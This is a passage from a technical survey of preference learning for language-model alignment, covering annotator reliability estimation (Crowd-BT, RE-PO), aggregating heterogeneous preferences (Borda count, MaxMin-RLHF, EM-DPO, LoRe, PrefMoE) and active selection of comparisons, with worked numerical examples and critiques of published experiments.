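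The same $\beta$ implies a different error rate when the reward scale changes. In a case study, Freedman and colleagues treat COVID-19 tests as annotators, with a $\beta$ of 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for PCR tests. At a reward gap of 1, the tests would be right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time, which is plausible. But the rewards run from 0.5 to 8, so the gap can reach 7.5, where the antigen test would err only once in about 20,000 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues probably calculated the values on one scale and used them on another.

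For PRISM, Liu, Shi and Sun set $\beta$ to 1 for all 14 groups in the first topic and say that this ensures identifiability, meaning that the data can determine the remaining parameters. But all groups and topics share one reward function, so fixing a single value would be enough to set the scale. Fixing the other 13 assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic. If one group's true $\beta$ there is 2 and another's is 0.5, the fit will weigh their labels equally, which is the error the model was meant to remove. The distorted reward then affects the reliability estimates for the other 21 topics. A trainer could free the 13 values and see whether the model predicts held-out labels better. A single constraint would be too few only if the topics shared no reward parameters, but then each topic would need its own scale, which constraints on the first topic would not provide.

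Liu, Shi and Sun also tested the effect of wrong reliability values. In a simulation with true values between 0 and 2, they added a random amount of up to 3 to each, and the performance of the resulting policy remained stable. But they used the wrong values only to choose which comparisons to label and whom to ask, and every wrong value was too high, so the test provides little evidence about a reward model fitted with wrong values of $\beta$. Their PRISM experiments also compare ways of choosing queries, so they do not show whether 308 parameters predict preferences better than 14.

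If a model allows negative reliability, the sign becomes ambiguous too, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all predictions unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun allow negative reliability so that their model can describe annotators who tend to choose the worse response, and they remove the ambiguity with the fixed term $\psi_0$. In the example $s(x)=1+\gamma x$, people without a law degree have a reliability of 1 by definition, which settles both scale and sign. If those people chose the worse response more often than not, every estimated reward would have the wrong sign.

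They require only that $\psi_0$ is not identically zero, which is necessary but not sufficient. If $\psi$ also contains a constant, so that $s(x)=1+\gamma_0+\gamma_1x$, changing the two weights can double everyone's reliability, so the scale is again undetermined.

Ruling out negative values of $\beta$ does not solve the problem when most annotators are worse than chance. Suppose response A is better, one annotator chooses it 70% of the time, and two others, perhaps misled by the same false claim in B, choose it 30% of the time. With no $\beta$ below zero, the most likely fit ranks B above A, gives the two misled annotators a high $\beta$, and sets the third annotator's $\beta$ to zero. Only outside information, such as a few questions with known answers, can show that this ranking is backwards.

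### Estimating which labels are wrong

An older approach estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 for cases where several observers classify the same items and nobody knows the true classes. Their method uses expectation–maximization (EM). It estimates the probability of each possible true answer from the current estimates of the observers' error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats.

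Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the relative weights are $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$ for A and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ for B. A is therefore correct with probability 0.8, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, extended the idea to pairwise comparisons. It combines Bradley–Terry scores for the items with a reliability $\eta_k$ for each annotator, the probability that their label is not flipped:

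$$P(k \text{ prefers } A)=\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. Unlike $\beta$, this parameter allows for errors that remain common however obvious the answer is. An annotator with $\eta=0.8$ picks the better item 64% of the time at a gap of 1 and 80% of the time at a gap of 5. Someone with $\beta=0.57$ also scores 64% at a gap of 1 but reaches 95% at a gap of 5. A person who sometimes clicks the wrong button fits $\eta$ better, and one who struggles only with close calls fits $\beta$ better.

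### RE-PO: weighting labels while training a language model

Cao and colleagues presented RE-PO at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. RE-PO uses the same formula as Crowd-BT but replaces the scores of a fixed list of items with the preferences implied by the language model being trained. This lets it handle pairs that only one person has labelled.

Let $p$ be the model's current probability that the labelled winner really is the preferred response, and let $\eta$ be the annotator's reliability. The label could have arisen in two ways. Either the labelled winner is preferred and the annotator recorded this correctly, which has probability $p\eta$, or the other response is preferred and the annotator got it wrong, which has probability $(1-p)(1-\eta)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

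$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

With a reliability of $\eta=0.8$ and a model probability of $p=0.3$, the weight is $0.24/(0.24+0.14)=0.63$. The model favours the other response, but the annotator is reliable enough that the label is still more likely right than wrong. The weight falls below one half only when $p$ is less than $1-\eta$, which is 0.2 here.

The policy then trains on both possible orderings at once, with the loss

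$$-\big[w\log p+(1-w)\log(1-p)\big].$$

The annotator's new reliability, $\eta$, is the average weight of their labels. If four labels have weights of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, the new $\eta$ is 0.70. Recomputing this average over the whole dataset would be slow, so RE-PO moves each $\eta$ part of the way towards that annotator's average in the latest batch.

When RE-PO uses the DPO loss, a label pushes on the reward gap with strength $w-p$, compared with $1-p$ under ordinary DPO. In the example, that is 0.33 compared with 0.70. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of only 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.03. RE-PO therefore removes most of the influence that DPO gives to labels that contradict what the policy has learned. When the weights are computed from the current model, the direction of training for a pair reverses only if $\eta$ is below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues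 write that a weight near zero reverses it. If $\eta$ is above 0.5, $w$ is always larger than $p$, so even a highly suspect label slightly increases the reward gap in favour of its labelled winner.

The weights are useful only because the model generalises from other comparisons. If it could fit each label separately, EM would eventually treat every label as correct. For example, at a reliability of 0.8, fitting $p$ to the weight of 0.63 and recomputing raises the weight to 0.87, and another round raises it to 0.96.

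### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues trained two models from 2023–24, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with DPO and three related losses. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often another language model judges a model's answers to be better than reference answers, with a correction for length. Label smoothing is a simple alternative that treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong.

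| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothing | Llama: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points, though label smoothing beat RE-PO in two. The 7-point gain is probably optimistic because it came from a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1, the settings that scored best on that measure in this same benchmark. Changing either setting lowered the score from 35.5 to between 30.1 and 33.4, still above ordinary DPO's 28.5.

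The datasets in these eight comparisons, built with prompts from a collection called UltraFeedback, don't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as the work of one annotator. Every label then has the same reliability, and only the model's own probability can separate good labels from bad. Cao and colleagues note that this shared reliability is the average over the real annotators, but averaging discards useful information. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and another 55%, and they contribute equally many labels. At a model probability of 0.3, a label from the first person should get a weight of 0.89 and one from the second 0.34. With a shared reliability of 0.75, both get 0.56.

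Cao and colleagues also tested RE-PO with real annotator identities, using MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences from 227 annotators. RE-PO raised the DPO score from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. But on this dataset they compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO. They do not report a run with one shared reliability for all 227 people, which would show how much of the gain comes from knowing who gave each label.

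Most MultiPref annotators had an estimated reliability near 1, while a minority scored much lower. This pattern held for starting values from 0.80 to 0.99. Cao and colleagues describe the minority as noisy, but they did not check this against repeated questions or known answers, and some of these annotators may just have had different preferences.

Individual cases are easier to judge. In one, the prompt asked for only the number of a topic category. The response labelled as the winner gave the right number, then added a series of invented exercises, some with wrong answers. The losing response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037.

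Cao and colleagues also tested whether the estimates match known reliabilities. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added controlled amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, and trained a small model on those copies. The estimated reliability closely followed the true one, both for a single annotator and for two annotators when only one was noisy. This supports the method for random errors, which a model can detect because they contradict the remaining labels.

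### When the model confirms its own mistakes

RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability using the same model it is training on their labels. Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could increase the method's confidence in wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which all started with models already trained to follow instructions.

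A milder fault in the model can also distort the reliability estimates. Suppose the model overrates long answers. It gives a careful annotator's choices a probability of 0.9 on ordinary pairs, but gives her correct choices a probability of only 0.1 on pairs where the better answer is short. If she labels equal numbers of each and her estimated reliability starts at 0.8, the first three updates lower it to 0.64, 0.55 and 0.52, even if the model doesn't change. It settles at 0.5, where her labels have no influence. A colleague who always prefers the longer answer agrees with the model on both kinds of pairs, so his estimated reliability rises towards 1. Training then gives his labels more weight, which makes the model's bias worse.

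Joint estimation of $\beta$ has the same weakness, since it also measures reliability by agreement with the fitted reward. If most annotators share a bias, the fitted reward will include it, and the few who don't share it will appear unreliable.

The checks from the previous section provide evidence from outside the loop. A trainer can estimate reliability on questions with known answers and hold it fixed, or compare the loop's estimate with how often people repeat their own labels. Someone who gives the same answer 95% of the time when asked again has a slip rate of about 3%. If RE-PO estimates that person's reliability at 0.6, carelessness cannot be the reason for the low estimate. The person may have a consistent bias, the model may be wrong, or the person and the model may reflect different preferences.

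## Deciding what to learn when annotators want different things

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a reward gap of 3, and the other 40% prefer B by a gap of 6. All of them follow the Bradley–Terry model with equal care, so none is unreliable. The average gap is $0.6\times3-0.4\times6=-0.6$, which favours B. But the 60% choose A 95% of the time and the 40% choose A 0.25% of the time, so A wins 57% of the labels. A single reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of $\log(0.573/0.427)=0.29$ in favour of A.

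No annotator has a reward gap of 0.29, and the average gap across annotators has the opposite sign. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A person with a gap of 3 already picks their preferred response 95% of the time, so doubling the gap adds less than 5 percentage points. If the 40% preferred B by only 3, A would win 59% of the labels instead of 57%.

Policy training then magnifies the error. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and $\tau=0.1$, training on the fitted gap leads to a policy that produces A 95% of the time, whereas training on the average reward would reduce that to 0.25%.

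Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study this problem by dividing annotators into types, each with its own reward function. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here it is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

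where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset.

A high Borda count can go to a response that nobody likes much. In one example, a third of annotators give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third give the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 each for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one. But annotators prefer the medium summary to either of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks it first.

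The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains and how often. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and more labels would not fix this. They then estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

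### Which target to choose

Trainers who know that annotators differ have to decide what the model should learn. The table applies the main options to the 60/40 example.

| Target | What the model learns | What the trainer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | A is better by 0.29 | Nothing about annotators |
| Average reward | B is better by 0.6 | Annotator types, or for an approximation, which labels share an annotator |
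| Majority preference | A is better | Nothing about annotators |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Produce A a third of the time and B two-thirds | Each type's reward |
| Separate models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Each type's reward and each user's type |

**Average reward** gives everyone equal weight and takes the strength of their preferences into account. Shirali and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for it. Labels reveal only the gaps between rewards, so many sets of rewards fit the same labels. They prove under weak conditions that, among rules that combine the types' rewards for each response separately, only a weighted sum, plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the labels. Equal weight per person is the natural choice, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

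The case against averaging is that labels don't separate strength of preference from the rationality parameter $\beta$. The 40% might prefer B by only 3 and choose with a $\beta$ of 2. Their labels would be the same, but the average gap would be $0.6\times3-0.4\times3=0.6$ in favour of A. Averaging therefore treats decisive people as if they cared more, unless the trainer has other evidence of how careful they are.

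**Majority preference** avoids this problem because it doesn't compare how strongly annotators feel. But a group in the minority on every prompt never gets the response it prefers, however much it cares. With three or more responses, majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

**Protecting the worst-off group** is the aim of a method that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced. They first assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's labels, refit the models, and repeat. They then train one policy on

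$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise it.

Their experiments show how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the training data. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy for the smaller group dropped to 49% at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 42% at 10 to 1.

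The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. On three pairs of simulated groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the base model's 54% to 60% of the time for every group. Single-reward models trained with a 10 to 1 majority scored 45% to 46% for the minority. But the MaxMin models apparently learned from equal numbers of users, so single-reward models trained on equal numbers are a fairer comparison. For those minorities, the MaxMin models scored 60%, 56% and 56%, while these single-reward models scored 52%, 54% and 53%. The test used 50 prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 14 points. In another experiment, MaxMin-RLHF produced film reviews that were both positive and short, but the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about positivity, so their preferences didn't conflict.

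The objective also depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which cannot be inferred from the labels. Suppose the 60% give A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 0, and the 40% give A 0 and B 6. Each response's lowest reward is 0, so they tie. Adding 10 to both rewards of the 40% makes A win, and adding 10 to both rewards of the 60% instead makes B win.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this by minimizing the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with a policy trained for that group alone, so adding a constant to its rewards doesn't change it. Suppose a policy produces A with probability $p$. If we ignore the pull towards the reference policy, the 60% lose $3(1-p)$ and the 40% lose $6p$. The larger loss is smallest at $p=1/3$, where both groups lose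 2. This calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so a handful of people with extreme preferences could pull the policy as far as the 40% do.

**Separate models** can give each group what it wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. The developer has to train more models and work out which group each user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues add that a single model may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

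### How much the trainer must know about annotators

If labels are anonymous, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward. The 57% of labels for A could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29. The data would be identical, but the average reward would favour A instead of B. Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous preference model with at least two responses and two annotator types.

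Methods that use anonymous labels therefore need assumptions that exclude such cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, replace the usual loss with one that depends only on whether the model predicts the winner. They prove that under "mild assumptions" their estimator ranks responses in the same order as the average reward. In simulations with artificial personas, it disagreed with the population's true preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. But on a single pair, minimizing this kind of loss means choosing the response that most annotators prefer, which is A in the 60/40 example, so the assumptions must exclude that example.

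Knowing which labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. Let $h$ be the reward gap implied by the policy, and let $v$ be the variance across annotators in their probability of choosing A. Shirali and colleagues replace DPO's predicted probability $\sigma(h)$ with

$$\sigma(h)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,\frac{v}{\sigma'(h)^2}.$$

When annotators differ, two labels from one person match more often than labels from two people, and the difference between these match rates determines $v$. A model trained on pairs of labels from the same annotator can estimate $v$, which is 0.217 in the 60/40 example. Ordinary DPO sets $\sigma(h)=0.573$ and gets a gap of 0.29 in favor of A. Setting the corrected formula to 0.573 gives a gap of 1.26 in favor of B. This gap has the right sign but is about twice the true average of 0.6, because the formula is an approximation that becomes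 less accurate as disagreement grows.

An exact method exists if annotators of every type label every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose three annotators from the 60% group and two from the 40% group label each pair. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if all five agree, the log-odds that they chose A are $3\times3-2\times6=-3$. Dividing by five gives the average gap of −0.6. But the five would agree on only about one pair in 9,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every pair on which annotators disagree.

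The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Standard DPO on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous-only loss agreed on 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. To build the training data, they resampled the three types' labels for each pair until all three matched, so the method never had to discard a pair. A real project would also have to pay for labels on pairs where annotators disagreed.

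As a more practical method, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each annotator type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the data with the average and running ordinary DPO. This uses every label but requires knowing the annotators' types.

### Finding types that nobody recorded

Annotators' types are hard to infer when each annotator gives only one two-way label. Suppose half the population has the reward function $r$ and the other half has $-r$. If $\Delta$ is the first response's reward under $r$ minus the second's, one half chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ and the other half with probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The population as a whole therefore chooses the first response 50% of the time for every pair. A population that is indifferent between all responses would produce the same distribution of labels, so adding more annotators would not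 help distinguish the two.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison still splits 50–50. But in a three-way choice, A and C each win 44% of the time and B wins 12%, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time.

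Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, and that people choose according to the extension of Bradley–Terry to several options. With infinitely many people and one choice from each, the data determine the distribution of $\theta$ in the population if

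- people choose from at least three responses;
- the features of every response vary over an open set that contains zero;
- a person's $\theta$ is independent of the features of the responses they see;
- the moments $m_l=\int\lVert\theta\rVert^l f(\theta)\,d\theta$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$, which stops them from growing too quickly.

Most common distributions satisfy the condition on moments. The independence condition is harder to meet. A three-way version of PRISM would not have met it, because participants wrote their own prompts, so people with different values probably saw different responses. The open-set condition is also hard to meet, because a real dataset contains a finite number of responses described by thousands of features. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem recovers only how preferences are distributed in the population. One choice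 per person is rarely enough to tell which type that person is.

Two-way labels can also work if each person gives enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's $\theta$ can be calculated from as many suitably varied comparisons as there are features, if the person's probability of choosing each response is known. A single label gives only a rough idea of that probability. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, but the PRISM data described earlier contain only about 28 comparisons per person.

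To find types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation–maximization. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one policy for each of $K$ types. It estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ as

$$q_{ik}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(\text{label }j\text{ of annotator }i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}s_l\prod_j P_l(\text{label }j\text{ of annotator }i)},$$

where $s_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability under that type's policy. It then trains each policy on everyone's labels, weighted by $q_{ik}$, and repeats. For example, suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator's three labels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under one policy and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 under the other. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator's labels get a weight of 0.85 in training the first policy and 0.15 in training the second. RE-PO's weights,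 by contrast, estimate whether a label is correct.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one answer. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality predicted the choices of users with that personality.

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
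|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly worsened results for the third. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in each answer, since choosing the best of three settles two comparisons. The large gap to the last row shows that types can be hard to find in a finite dataset even when infinite data would identify them.

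In a second experiment, users simulated from opinion polls in four countries answered 32 questions each. Average accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO and 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Combining the EM-DPO policies to limit regret made a clearer difference. It cut the worst-off group's regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

### A few numbers for each person

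Types are a coarse description of people, and a full reward model for each person needs too many labels. Low-rank models take a middle course. In LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, user $u$ has the reward

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V w_u.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a vector of features from a pretrained reward model, $V$ contains $K$ reward directions shared by all users, and $w_u$ holds this user's $K$ weights. Suppose the two directions are brevity and warmth, and the first response scores 2 higher on brevity and 1 higher on warmth than the second. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 prefers the first response by 2.5, while a user with weights of −1 and 0.5 prefers the second by 1.5. With eight directions, fitting each person's weights means estimating only eight numbers from 28 labels.

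When there is only one direction, $w_u$ plays the same role as the rationality parameter $\beta$ from the previous section, except that it can be negative. The 60/40 example is such a case, with a weight of 3 for the 60% and −6 for the 40%. The same negative weight could describe either an annotator who gets comparisons backwards or one who wants the opposite.

Two papers examine what the shared directions capture. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users have in common from what divides them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out how diverse users must be for their labels to identify the directions that affect decisions. Diversity matters because labels cannot reveal a direction that no user in the data cares about. A model may also miss a direction that matters to only a few users, since leaving it out barely reduces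 the overall fit.

It is less clear how much these models gain from each user's labels. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared LoRe and several related models with a new ranking method that needs no labelled comparisons from the user. The new method matched the best low-dimensional reward model within noise on all three datasets. The test measured overlap with reference texts, so it provides little evidence about conflicts over values. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a description of the user improved reward models' predictions with some underlying models but not others.

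### Mixtures that never see the annotator

Some mixture models have several reward functions but no information about who gave each label. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, built one for simulated robots. Four "experts" each score a clip $c$, and a small network called a router decides how much each score counts:

$$r(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(c)\,r_k(c),\qquad \sum_k g_k(c)=1.$$

An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all four experts equally.

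The router's weights $g_k$ depend only on the clip, so PrefMoE still learns a single reward function and makes the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about a pair. In the 60/40 example, it would learn the same gap of 0.29 as any other single reward function.

On six walking and running tasks, with labels from 100 crowd workers, robots trained with PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for robots trained with a one-expert version of the same model. On five manipulation tasks, PrefMoE's average success rate was 74.6%, compared with 73.4% for the one-expert model, and PrefMoE was worse on two of the five. When the researchers varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 but kept the number of labels fixed, PrefMoE's score barely changed, while the one-expert model's score fell.

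Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts capture different preferences, but at least part of PrefMoE's benefit probably comes from averaging four experts or from the larger model. When Yuan's team randomly flipped an additional 30% of the labels, PrefMoE's lead on the walking and running tasks grew from 7 points to 17, even though random flips contain no preferences to capture. Testing a one-expert model of the same size would help to show where the benefit comes from.

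### When a minority looks like noise

Estimators of reliability assume that everyone shares one reward, so they can mistake a different preference for poor work. In the 60/40 example, suppose a trainer fits a shared reward and a rationality parameter $\beta \ge 0$ for each annotator. The most likely fit gives the 60% a $\beta$ of 1 and the 40% a $\beta$ of 0, so the 40%'s labels no longer affect the estimated reward. A's estimated advantage rises from 0.29 without this correction to 3. If the target is the average reward, the correction has made the estimate worse.

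RE-PO can go further and reverse the votes of the 40% who prefer B. Suppose the model already gives A a probability of 0.95, and one of these annotators starts with a reliability of 0.9. That person's label for B gets a weight of 0.32. If their reliability then drops to 0.32, the next weight is 0.02, and RE-PO treats the label almost entirely as a vote for A.

Filters that remove suspicious labels carry a similar risk. Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME, which drops or flips labels that conflict with the model's predictions, to a fixed dataset. On three of the five manipulation tasks, RIME did worse than a basic reward model without a filter. They think it discarded genuinely ambiguous pairs. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the differences were about 3 points, within the variation between runs, and they did not check whether the discarded pairs were ambiguous.

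Several checks can reveal the mistake before the trainer discards anyone's labels:

- **Ask the same people again.** In the example, the 40% would repeat their answers 99.5% of the time and the 60% only 91% of the time. The annotators with the lowest reliability scores are the most consistent.
- **Compare the low-scoring annotators with one another.** Two people who guess agree half the time. Two members of the 40% would agree 99.5% of the time.
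- **Fit a model with two types and test it on held-out labels.** In the example, two types would predict 97% of labels correctly. A shared reward that treats the 40% as guessers would expect to predict 77%, and would actually get only 57% right.
- **Report accuracy for each group.** In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1. If one weights the groups by their size, overall accuracy is 69% at both of those ratios, so it hides the drop.
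- **Let annotators declare a tie.** *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement in two-way labels can come from lasting differences, from ties hidden by a forced choice, or from both. Without a tie option, an indifferent person looks like a careless one.

Annotators who answer consistently and agree with one another are not guessing, but they may share a bias or be colluding to mislead the trainer. To distinguish such a group from a minority with different values, the trainer needs to ask questions with known answers and examine what the group prefers.

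## Choosing which comparisons to label and whom to ask

A developer can generate pairs of responses cheaply but has to pay for every human label. Active learning is meant to get more out of each payment. The developer uses the current reward model to predict which new label would improve it most, obtains that label, refits the model and repeats. Some methods choose only the comparison, some only the annotator, and some both.

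### How much one label adds

Fisher information measures how far one more label should narrow down an unknown quantity, such as the reward gap $\Delta$ between responses A and B. Suppose an annotator with rationality parameter $\beta$ chooses A with probability $p=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and let $y$ be 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. The log-probability of the label is $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\beta(y-p)$. The Fisher information is the variance of that slope:

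$$I(\Delta)=\beta^2\,p(1-p).$$

After $n$ labels, the estimated gap has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, where $I$ is the information each label carries about the gap. If each label carries twice the information, the trainer needs half as many labels for the same standard error.

A higher $\beta$ increases the first factor but decreases the second, because it makes the annotator's answer more predictable. The table gives the information in one label from each of three annotators.

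| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.06 | 4.92 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |

On a close pair, the most reliable annotator is the most informative. At a gap of 1, however, the annotator with $\beta=5$ chooses A 99.3% of the time and has a 51% chance of choosing it 100 times in a row. A trainer who saw those 100 answers would know that A is better, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 10. The annotator with $\beta=3$ would choose B about five times in 100, and the trainer could estimate the gap from the number of mistakes. Answers are most informative about a given gap $\Delta$ when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, which corresponds to choosing the better response 92% of the time.

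Barnett, Freedman and colleagues drew attention to how an error-prone annotator can be more informative than a reliable one in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023). Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and, for each randomly drawn pair, asks the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. A perfectly reliable annotator would choose A in both cases, so the trainer would learn nothing about the gap. An annotator with $\beta=1$ chooses B 38% of the time if the gap is 0.5 but only 12% of the time if it is 2. If they choose B, the probability of the smaller gap rises from 50% to 76%. On average, one answer from this annotator lowers the variance of the estimated gap from 0.56 to 0.51.

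### When mistakes help

The advantage of less reliable annotators disappears if the trainer only wants to know which response is better. Suppose the gap is either 1 in favour of A or 1 in favour of B, with equal probability. One answer from an annotator with $\beta=1$ lowers the variance of the gap from 1 to 0.79, and one from an annotator with $\beta=5$ lowers it to 0.03.

The size of a gap can still matter for decisions. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average value of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better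 choice. The student ranks the three types in the same order in both cases, so the system can't choose the right conference from that order alone.

To infer a gap's size from an annotator's mistakes, the trainer must know their $\beta$ accurately. If an annotator chooses A 95% of the time, the gap is about 1 if their $\beta$ is 3 but about 1.5 if it is 2. Barnett and colleagues assume that the trainer knows every annotator's $\beta$ in advance.

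Mistakes must also become rarer as the gap grows if they are to reveal its size. Someone who clicks the wrong button 5% of the time on every clear pair reveals nothing about the gap by doing so. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information at a gap of 1 falls from 0.41 to 0.18 for $\beta=3$ and from 0.17 to 0.02 for $\beta=5$. Random answers remove the largest share of the information where the annotator would otherwise have been nearly certain, because a rare choice of B might be a slip.

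### Spreading information over the whole reward model

In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta$, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on $z$, the difference between the two responses' features. Each label then adds $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix $H$, which measures how much information the labels provide about each weight and each combination of weights.

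In a D-optimal design, labels are chosen to make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible. The region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so a larger determinant means a smaller region. Suppose the labels so far carry 8 units of information about the weight on accuracy and 2 about the weight on friendliness, with no overlap, so the determinant is $8\times2=16$. One more unit about accuracy would raise it to $9\times2=18$, while one more about friendliness would raise it to $8\times3=24$, so the friendliness comparison is the one to label.

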